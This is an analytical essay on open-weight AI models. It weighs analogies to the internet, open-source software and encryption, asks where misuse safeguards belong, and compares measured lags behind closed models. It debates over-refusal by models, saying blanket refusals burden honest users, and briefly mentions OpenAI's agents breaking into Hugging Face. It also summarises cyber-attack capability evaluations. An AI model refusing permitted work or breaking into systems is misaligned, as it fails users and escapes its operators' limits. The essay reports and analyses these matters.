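Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that restriction can make misuse harder to see. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose access to good open models to turn to unapproved tools, offshore providers and smuggled chips. Partly auditable activity would then move to places where almost nobody can audit it. Blumenthal and Clark similarly thought that controls inside the internet would lead users to hide their traffic.

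The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that their staff were using prohibited public AI tools. But those staff were breaking an employer's rule, often by using hosted services whose providers can see every request. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025, which had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That proves that people evade export controls, but not that the controls failed to reduce the total number of chips reaching restricted buyers. Smuggling chips is also a much more expensive way to get a capability than downloading a model.

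A more basic answer is that nobody can already see what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers, so restriction cannot hide that use. It can only hide use that now runs through companies that host open models and keep records, and only if those companies' customers move abroad. Gomes accepts that governed alternatives, such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access, would keep more of this use auditable. The tiered proposals include such alternatives and leave weaker models free to download, so most people would have no reason to go elsewhere.

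The objection is stronger in countries that have little computing power of their own. Gomes cites research that found only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. If the strongest models were available only as hosted services, a ministry in most other countries would have to send its data abroad to use one, on terms set by a foreign company and possibly a foreign government. Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that giving vetted researchers access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

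## The view that control moves to other hands

Some people doubt that control ever disappears. They think the internet's operators gave up power that governments, search engines, app stores, payment firms and cloud companies later acquired, and that something similar will happen with open-weight models. They expect different people to be in charge, most likely whoever supplies what users still need once the open part is free. Those who welcome open weights and those who fear them, by contrast, mostly agree that openness takes control away from the centre. The letter's signatories expect this to bring freedom, while Seger and colleagues fear a permanent loss of control.

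### How a state can act through a bank

In the 1990s many enthusiasts believed that the internet would escape national law, since a website could operate from one country and serve people in all the others. Goldsmith and Wu (2006), in *Who Controls the Internet?*, replied that governments still control the internet by coercing local intermediaries, the companies a website relies on to reach people in a country, such as internet providers, search engines and banks. These companies have offices and assets there even if the website does not.

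Online gambling is a good example. In 2002 about 1,800 gambling sites operated from outside the United States, and Americans supplied between 50% and 70% of the industry's revenue, according to GAO's *Internet Gambling* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors. American law was hard to enforce against companies abroad, and Congress had been trying and failing to pass a ban since 1996.

But many gamblers paid by credit card. A card payment request travels through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses it. Visa and Mastercard had created a code that marked a payment as gambling, so the issuing bank could refuse it automatically. In June 2002 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, persuaded Citibank, the country's largest card issuer, to refuse all such payments, which required no change to the internet or the casinos' computers.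 The deal covered Citibank's customers nationwide, according to Fox News' *Citibank agrees to ban internet gambling with its credit cards*.

Analysts at the investment bank Bear Stearns, cited by GAO, forecast that the card companies' restrictions could cut the industry's growth in 2003 from 43% to 20%, leaving revenue at about $4.2 billion instead of a projected $5.0 billion. Even under this forecast, the industry would still grow. Some casinos disguised their payments with the wrong code, and some gamblers used online payment services that hid the purpose of the payments from their bank. PayPal's gambling business grew as more card companies refused these payments, Spitzer said in Associated Press' *New York Online Gambling Case Settled* (2002). He reached a settlement with PayPal too.

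In 2006, Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which forbade illegal gambling businesses to accept most kinds of payment and enlisted banks to help stop the money. Within days, publicly traded gambling companies announced that they would take no more American bets, and their shares lost more than $7 billion in value, according to Walters in *On Second Thought…*. Yet regulators never found a way for banks to identify the illegal payments. Rose (2009), in *New Internet Gaming Regulations*, wrote that they "gave up" because they could not define what was unlawful or track individual transactions. The publicly traded companies had left the American market long before then, presumably because they had too much to lose by waiting to see whether banks could block the payments.

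The law professors Goldsmith and Wu thought that such controls "need not be perfect to be effective". Movius (2007), reviewing their book in *Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, Who Controls the Internet?*, objected that the people who get round controls can matter a great deal, and that the book overemphasised the state. MacCarthy (2010), a former senior executive at Visa, agreed in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters* that payment firms could control specific illegal activities online. But a firm that works in many countries cannot easily enforce all their conflicting laws, so he wanted governments to coordinate those laws if they were going to rely on such firms.

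### Why open systems close

Users may also want more control. *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) calls technology "generative" if it lets unrelated people without credentials build new things and share them. The internet and the personal computer were generative because they accepted programs from strangers, which also left them open to attack. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and brought between 1,000 and 6,000 computers almost to a halt. Engineers responded mostly by calling for better ethics, since any effective remedy would have damaged the openness that made the internet useful.

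That was tolerable while people wrote viruses for fun. By 2003 people were making money from viruses and spam. That year a researcher put a computer online that appeared to forward anyone's email. Spammers found it within ten hours, and 66 hours later they had tried to send 229,468 messages through it to more than 3 million recipients.

Zittrain expected ordinary people to tire of this and choose products that ran only approved programs. An early example was the TiVo television recorder, which was built on Linux but did not let its owners add their own programs. Automatic updates also gave companies power over products they had already sold. In 2001 the satellite broadcaster DirecTV sent a signal that destroyed the hacked cards people were using to watch for free. Zittrain feared that power would shift from people at the edges of the network to software companies, and to the governments and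 litigants who could pressure them. He thought advocates of an open internet should accept some compromises in the network to prevent this.

He was right about phones. Apple opened the iPhone's App Store in 2008 and insisted on approving every program in it. His prediction fits personal computers less well, since they still run software that nobody has approved. If his reasoning applies to AI, abuse of open models could lead most people to prefer filtered services run by large companies, even while the weights stay public. A company can also build a closed product from an open model, as TiVo did with Linux.

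Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, puts more of the blame on the companies. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), he argues that today's big platforms championed open standards and open access to broadband while they were growing, then closed their own systems once they dominated. He says they used openness "as a ladder" and pulled it up behind them. In Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), he describes much the same cycle as O'Reilly and thinks that AI is starting to consolidate.

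Wheeler credits the internet's openness to government action as well as to its design. Telephone companies had to let others use their lines on equal terms, which allowed researchers to build the early internet over them. Antitrust cases opened AT&T's patents in 1956 and led IBM to separate its software from its hardware in 1969. If he is right, publishing a protocol or a model does not keep a market open unless rules also restrain the companies around it.

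He names data, computing power and models as the three chokepoints in AI. Three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, according to research he cites from MIT and Georgia Tech. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications needed costly changes. Open weights would have prevented that disruption, but they do much less about control of data and computing power. Wheeler's story about the ladder also fits the cloud companies better than the model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded too late to have grown on the open internet of the 1990s, though both rely on older companies for computing power and money.

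### What an open model leaves in other hands

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the broadest version of this argument in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They point out that an AI system also depends on data, human labour, programming tools and computing power. They see value in letting outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but openness does not by itself change who owns the rest. A startup that adapts an open model may still have to rent processors from a large cloud company and find customers through a large platform, and it probably can't afford to train the model's successor. The three researchers also think companies use the language of openness to influence regulation in their favour.

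Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and signed the July letter, thinks power is moving to the software around the model. This software, often called a harness, determines what an AI application can look up, remember and do. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Krikorian points out that two developers could use the same model, one for a scam-call operation and the other for a nurse-advice line. He compares people who depend on a closed harness to farmers who bought their tractors outright but found that the manufacturer still controlled the software.

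Krikorian also cites a Mozilla report that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue. He takes this as a sign of where companies are capturing value. But several companies can host the same open model and compete on price, so the low revenue could equally mean that customers are paying less. To show that someone else has gained control, he would need evidence that those customers find it hard to leave.

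### The comparison with Huawei

In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, looks for that kind of dependence between countries. Sharma compares Chinese open-weight models with the telecom equipment that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE sold around the world. Chinese state credit helped poorer countries buy networks they could not otherwise afford. American officials worried about spying, but there is no publicly confirmed case of China using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. Sharma thinks China gained its power by being the supplier everyone had to return to.

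Ethiopia took $1.5 billion in credit through ZTE in 2006 to build a national network. No Western lender would offer the same without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded enormous contracts without competition and lost so much bargaining power that it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. The United States found it expensive to remove Chinese equipment even from its rural networks. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, so it had to find another $3 billion, and the work is unfinished after six years.

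Sharma argues that free weights now do what cheap credit did then. A government gets the model for almost nothing but needs chips, cloud services, tools and engineers to use it, and Chinese companies are eager to supply them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that turned out to be a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. Malaysia withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, and Sharma says this also showed how much leverage Washington had. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to its cloud.

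The models may also create demand for Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used a data format intended for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its latest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. American companies also use free models to sell other things. Sharma thinks the difference is that the Chinese state supports the chips and data centres the models run on.

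The other source of leverage Sharma describes is the next release. Any model will fall behind in time, and most countries can't train a better one themselves, so they depend on the developer to keep publishing new ones. Beijing is reportedly considering whether to restrict exports of China's best weights.

Sharma accepts that the comparison fails for the weight file, which a country can copy and keep without outside control. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. The leading regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately use both American and Chinese base models, the general models that developers adapt for particular uses. Sharma calls a ministry that could switch to an American base next quarter "a shopper". Dependence on Chinese models would become serious if adapted models, tools and trained engineers built up around them faster than users could switch.

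There are other reasons to expect weaker dependence on open models. Ethiopia had debts to repay and had installed one supplier's equipment. A ministry that downloads Qwen owes Alibaba nothing and can already choose among rival models. A model also doesn't need spare parts and repairs as a telephone network does. The comparison with Ethiopia fits much better when a government has also bought the chips and cloud services. Relying on a hardware supplier is a familiar problem, but Sharma argues that the free model may persuade the government to buy the rest.

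Power over a customer is also different from control over misuse. Spitzer could hurt offshore casinos because they needed the public to find and pay them. Even Goldsmith admitted to Greg Ross, an editor at American Scientist Online, that virus writing and password theft were "hard for any institution to stop on a global basis". A company that supplies a ministry's chips or its next model can put pressure on the ministry, but not on a criminal who runs an old model on his own computer. Control could therefore return in the way Sharma describes and still do little about the harms that worry Seger and colleagues.

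## The view that a model is too unlike a network for the comparison to hold

Optimists and pessimists about open weights both treat the internet's history as a guide, as do people who expect control to pass to new owners. A sceptic can reply that a model is too unlike a network for that history to settle much. The internet runs on protocols, and models differ from protocols in at least four ways. Some of these differences make open models look more dangerous than the internet was, and others make them look less likely to succeed.

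### Carrying things and making them

A protocol only moves what people have already made. A spammer on the early internet still had to write the message, and a hacker had to know how to break into a computer or find a program by someone who did. The network let them reach many more victims. A model can write the message or the program itself, so it also helps people who lack those skills.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, give examples of harm and benefit from open models. Criminals have used WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J, to write malware and phishing emails. In a Boston hospital, Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting possible diagnoses for complex cases.

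The internet's record of spam and break-ins is therefore a poor guide to how much harm or good open models will do. But the Web already contains a lot of know-how, and a model that repeats what a search would find adds little. The difference between a model and a network matters most for skills that are hard to learn online, which is why people argue so much about biology.

### A copy that needs nobody else

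A network protocol is useless to a single computer. A network of n computers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so two computers have one and 1,000 have 499,500. Each new user made the internet more useful to everyone else, which helped its open protocols displace rival protocols. By contrast, a private copy of a model answers its owner's questions just as well if nobody else has one.

This weakens the optimists' case. A company can replace an open model with a closed one without losing touch with anybody, so open models will not pull people in as the internet did. The standards and software around models do have some pull. Nobel and colleagues think Meta released Llama partly to make its design an industry standard. They also point out that developers who use Nvidia's chips need its programming interface, CUDA, which makes it hard to move to another company's hardware. But this kind of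 pull favours a particular supplier, whether or not its products are open.

Misuse of a downloaded model is also harder to control because the user doesn't depend on banks and customers the way the offshore casinos did. Gomes notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio can run compressed models on consumer hardware. However, a phishing email written with a private copy still has to reach its victim, usually through a mail provider that filters spam, so other people can often intercept what the model produces.

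### Many files instead of one system

The internet is one live system whose parts have to stay compatible. Changing a basic protocol means persuading operators all over the world, so old mistakes can last for decades. Models are separate files, so a developer can change the design completely in the next release without consulting anyone who uses the current one. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and users were increasingly publishing their own altered versions.

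Because models don't have to be compatible with one another, a developer that finds a better safeguard can build it into its next model immediately. But this also removes a source of pressure to update the models already in circulation. People on a network can use compatibility to push others into improving. For example, a browser can refuse to connect to a website that uses outdated encryption, which gives the site's owner a strong reason to update. A model running on someone's own computer doesn't rely on another system that could refuse to connect to it.

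### Paying for the next model

A few engineers can write a protocol, but a frontier model is very expensive to train, as Konwinski pointed out. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a trained model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but the capacity to train the best models is still concentrated. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, and China has about 15%.

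*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the result using the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Ostrom distinguished a resource that anyone may take from, with no rules, from one that its users govern together. Open weights alone give everyone access but no role in governance. People who download Llama have no say in how Meta trains the next version or whether it publishes one. The internet's protocols were closer to a commons in Ostrom's sense, since engineers from many organisations could help revise them.

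There has been at least one exception. The BigScience collaboration trained BLOOM, an openly licensed model with 176 billion weights, on a publicly funded national supercomputer. This shows that a large model can be built collectively, though funders may not keep paying for such projects as the cost of the best models rises.

Openness in AI therefore depends on a few suppliers continuing to publish, and some have already stopped releasing their best work. This is the most serious difference for anyone who expects open models to repeat the internet's success. Having so few suppliers also makes control easier, because a government can identify the organisations able to train a frontier model and make demands of them before they publish. Governments could not identify in advance everyone who might invent a new use for the internet. But the organisations are in rival countries, so one government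 cannot reach all of them.

### The end-to-end argument applied to safety

Even where the internet's history is not a useful guide to AI models, its design theory may still be. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell harmful use from harmless use, so most safeguards against misuse belong outside the model. Although they don't mention networks, their well-known argument has the same form as the end-to-end argument.

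The main example given for this view is phishing. A phishing email may tell the reader that a deadline is close and that they must follow a link, but a colleague could write the same words. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Propaganda raises the same problem. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it to summarise true news stories, then add the misleading context without its help.

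Saltzer and colleagues had reasoned the same way about duplicate messages. A user who gets no response from a remote computer may try to log in again. The network can delete copies it created by accident, but it cannot distinguish the second login from a new message. Only the program receiving the logins has the information to recognise the repeat. A model asked for an urgent-sounding email is in the network's position, because the facts that matter are somewhere else.

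Saltzer and colleagues also gave two reasons why putting a function at a low level can add more overhead. The function burdens even applications that don't need it, and the low level often has less information, so it does the job less efficiently. Both reasons apply to a model that refuses requests. If it refuses to write persuasive emails, honest marketers are restricted by a protection they don't need. If it guesses which requests are harmful, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to refuse some innocent requests and still fail to prevent misuse.

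Neither argument rules out checks at the lower level. Saltzer and colleagues accepted that an incomplete check inside the network could improve performance, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think refusal training is useless. A trained refusal may stop a lot of casual misuse. It would be a mistake to rely on it as a guarantee and leave out the other checks, as the programmers at MIT did with their network.

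Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. On this view, whether a model is open or closed may not matter much for safety. They grant closed models one notable advantage, since the provider can review an account's requests, perhaps hundreds of them, and spot a pattern that no single request would reveal. They wanted anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

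They also cited their work with colleagues, which found that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to create sexual images of people without their consent. The finding on software flaws is now old, since it came more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Developers already build some safeguards into the software around a model. With Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, for example, a developer can set the topics an application will discuss and filter personal information out of its answers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this approach as relying for safety on several checks that people can inspect, instead of a single guarantee by the model. These tools typically check individual inputs and outputs, so they can miss harm that develops over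 many steps.

Moving a safeguard outside the model doesn't make it perfect either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, a guard program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on a particular phrase, but not for a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do. For a rule like that, a guard that misses nothing must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. The proof doesn't show how often a good guard would make mistakes in practice.

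### Where the argument stops working

Some requests are dangerous in almost any context. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They originally included sexual images made without consent, but corrected the article after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person in the picture agreed. They added that having a model refuse to produce any nudes is still worthwhile, because much less is lost than if it refused to write emails.

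That correction contains a more general rule. Suppose that a share m of the people making a certain kind of request mean harm, that refusing each of them prevents harm worth H on average, and that refusing an honest person loses value v. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

m × H > (1 − m) × v

In an example with invented figures, one persuasive email in 1,000 is part of a fraud that costs $100, and an honest email is worth $1 to its writer. Refusing to write the emails prevents 10 cents of harm per request and loses about $1. If only one in 10,000 people asking how to make a virus more contagious means harm, but refusing each of those prevents $50 million of expected damage, then refusing everyone prevents $5,000 of harm per request. That is worthwhile even if the answer is worth $1,000 to every honest researcher, and it doesn't require the model to identify who is asking.

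Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the second example. They argued that information about making pathogens was already easy to find, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells safely and spreading the result. They also argued that most of the questions someone making a pathogen would ask are about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. Their argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, given how well gpt-oss later did on questions about practical laboratory work. They also left out the possibility of refusing only a narrow set of questions that few honest people ask. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) seems right to reply, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others do not, and that developers have to judge each case.

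The other problem is more serious for open weights. Safeguards in the surrounding system work only if the person running it wants them. Someone who downloads the weights to commit fraud controls that system and will not install a tool such as NeMo Guardrails, though a hospital would.

In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, a 2011 sequel to their earlier paper, Clark and Blumenthal noted a similar uncertainty about what counts as an "end" of the internet. A mail server, for example, is not part of the network's routing equipment, but it does not seem like an end either, because the people exchanging messages are somewhere else. "Outside the model" is just as vague. It can mean in the attacker's own software, at the victim's mail provider or at a company in between, and only the provider and the company in between have any reason to stop the attack.

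Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds where there is a defence on the victim's side, as there is for phishing. They admit that such defences can place a great burden on the rest of society, since everyone has to learn, for example, that a realistic video may be fake. The argument works badly where there is no such defence, and people have no equivalent of a spam filter against a new virus. In such cases, the last reliable safeguard is whatever the developer does before it publishes the weights, including deciding not to publish them.

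### Responsibility follows control

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, argues that everyone involved should share the work of safety and answer for the decisions they control. A model's developer controls its training, testing and release. A site such as Hugging Face controls which checks it runs on uploaded files and what it tells users about a model's origin. A company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

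This fits accidents well. A coding assistant may generate a command that would erase a database, but whether it runs depends on the permissions someone gave the assistant. Buytaert compares this to road safety. Carmakers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

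In the bar example, the bartender can see the customer, but a developer that publishes weights never meets the people who use them. If an anonymous criminal controls everything that happens after the download, holding that criminal fully responsible may be fair, but it does not prevent any harm.

Buytaert, who co-founded the software company Acquia, supports open weights but accepts that in the worst cases a release could be the last moment when anybody has meaningful control. He would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had made catastrophe that much easier, though he thought one eventually would. His test is close to the condition under which waiting is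 worthwhile, except that he puts the burden of proof on the government.

### Open-source software as a rival comparison

The usual alternative to comparing open models with a network is comparing them with open-source software. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) agree that open models share some of the strengths of open-source software, including testing by outsiders, but they think the comparison fails on how people improve the software.

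Open-source projects rely on two practices, pull requests and forks. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can inspect and add to the original. Intel and AMD regularly send changes to Linux so that it works well on their chips, and other users benefit. A fork is a copy of a project that someone develops in a new direction. Apple built Darwin, the open-source core of its Mac and iPhone operating systems, from earlier open-source work.

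Nobel and colleagues argue that neither reviewing outsiders' changes nor forking works properly with weights alone. A programmer can explain what a changed line of code will do, but nobody can confidently predict the effect of changing some of a model's billions of numbers, so a maintainer would have no good way to review such a change. A real fork would need the original training data, which most developers keep secret. The data cannot be recovered from the weights, because training compresses it and loses much of the detail. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, but they have to repeat the work when the developer publishes a better one.

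People who hold this view conclude that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build its successor. That is slightly too strong, because an outsider with enough computing power can continue training published weights on new data. But few outsiders have that much computing power, and those who do can usually train their own models.

The same limits help explain why models are harder to repair than ordinary software. Outsiders who noticed that a model overused the word "delve" could only guess why, and one guess was that the training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. People who find deeper faults may have to ask the original developer to fix them, much as they would with a closed product. Nobel and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, since criminals also find it harder to build on weights alone than on a fully open model.

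In their later article they add that companies publish models for commercial reasons, whereas a belief in sharing helped to create open-source software. This contrast is weaker, because they acknowledge that company employees now make more than half of all open-source contributions, and that Google gained customers by giving away its Android phone system without making it easier for anyone to compete with it. Open-source software is a reasonable guide to why companies publish models, though a poor guide to what volunteers can do with them.

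### Encryption as a rival comparison

Gomes prefers to compare weights with encryption software. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because people could copy the code. Export controls work better on physical goods that officials can trace. Gomes thinks weights are more like encryption than like uranium centrifuges, and concludes that governments should regulate the chips instead.

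One proposal, FlexHEG, would seal AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with an extra processor that checks how people use the chips. A chip could prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes admits that older chips would keep working for years without such checks, and that a government could abuse the system to shut down computing it disliked. To prevent such abuse, several independent parties would have to approve any order to restrict a chip.

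The comparison holds for published weights but is much less useful for unpublished ones. American officials tried to contain strong encryption with export controls, but the mathematics was public and a competent programmer anywhere could turn it into working code. Very few organisations can make a frontier model, so withholding one at least delays its spread. The failure of the export controls is a good reason not to expect recalling published weights to work, but not a good reason to think that restraint before release is pointless.

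Gomes's proposal also depends on a point where the comparison fails. Encryption runs on any computer, so controlling chips would have done little to stop it. Chip controls make sense for AI only because the largest models need specialised hardware. But Gomes also describes compressed models running on consumer machines, which suggests that the controls would apply mainly to training and large-scale use and would not affect someone running a smaller model at home.

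None of the three comparisons accounts for the cost of training or for a model's ability to supply skill. Of the three, software shares the most features with models. Internet protocols are a better guide to permission than to most of the other features.

| Feature of an open-weight model | Internet protocols | Open-source software | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can use it without asking permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
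| Nobody can recall published copies | Yes, but users have to stay compatible with others | Yes | Yes |
| One copy is useful on its own | No | Mostly | For private files, but not for messages |
| Users can change their own copy freely | No, or they lose contact with others | Yes | Only if the other party makes the same change |
| Outsiders can run it but not fully understand or repair it | No, the rules are readable | No, the code is readable | No, the methods are readable |
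| A strong new version needs one very large investment | No | Rarely, because contributors share the work | No |
| The strongest versions need specialised chips | No | Rarely | No |
| It can do some of an attacker's skilled work | No | Sometimes, as with hacking tools | No |

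## How far and how fast capability spreads

Open weights can move capability to the edge only if strong models are available to download and people there have machines that can run them. The best downloadable models have usually been less than a year behind the best closed ones, but far fewer people can run them than download them.

### Months behind the best closed models

Researchers usually measure the lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. By this measure, the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by an average of four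 months between 1 January and 28 May 2026.

For each day in the period, Epoch takes the highest-scoring open-weight model released by then and finds the last date on which the best model in existence was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops.

The estimated lag depends a lot on what "clearly better" means. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. If an open model beats an older record holder in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch treats it as having caught up. This test is generous, because a model that is probably slightly worse can pass. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

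For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. On the stricter test, K2.6 had not caught up. But their plausible ranges overlap, at 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini, so the two might well count as equal on the generous test.

Small differences in score can therefore change the lag by months. Suppose that a closed model comes out in January and a better one in April, and that in June an open model scores almost the same as January's. If the open model scores slightly higher, the stricter test gives a lag of two months, because no closed model beat it until April. If it scores slightly lower, the lag is five months, counted from January.

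Epoch also measured the gap in points, and it averaged 8 in the first five months of 2026. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months. Four months therefore looks like a low estimate, at least partly because of the generous test.

Epoch gives two more reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can only score models with enough public results.

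### Cyber skills

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measured the lag on cyber skills alone. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4-Pro.

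The testers also ran each model ten times in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was probably longer than the four to seven months that AISI reported overall. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, so they don't show what either model could do to a well-protected company.

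For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. It also could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

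Later tests partly support that caution. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model when it came out. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on a separate cyber index. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the lag has grown since July, but there is little sign that it is still narrowing.

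### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3 looks much closer to the frontier on some other benchmarks. Its developer's paper, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, reports a score of 93.5 on graduate-level science questions, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of command-line work, K3 scores 88.3 and Sol scores 88.8. But on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scores 23.4 and Sol scores 32.3. The first two benchmarks alone would suggest that the lag had almost vanished, but they may be too easy to separate the best models, since several models score about the same on them.

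The measured lag also depends on the starting date. AISI counts from the release of the closed model that an open one matches, while Epoch counts from the day the frontier moved beyond that closed model. If GLM-5.2 was level with a model from February, and the next big jump came in April, Epoch's method would give a lag closer to two months than four.

On a personal site, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simpler formula:

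lag = D − T

An open model's lag is the time between the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the open model's release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which put it 3.4 months behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't predict how long open models will take to match that score.

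Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would take to do them. Mozilla calculates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The two figures are equivalent if the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, because 2^(4.4/5.5) is 1.74. If it doubled every four months, the same difference in ability would be a lag of only 3.2 months. A lag of a given number of months therefore means a bigger difference in ability when closed models improve faster.

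Mozilla also found a gap of only five points on Epoch's index on 1 September. That was five weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights, and a snapshot taken soon after a strong open release will usually show a smaller gap than an average over several months. Companies' decisions affect the lag too. Meta, for example, waited six months to publish a version of Muse Spark.

| Who measured it | What they compared | When | Lag in months |
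|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
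| Epoch AI | Cyber benchmarks combined | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

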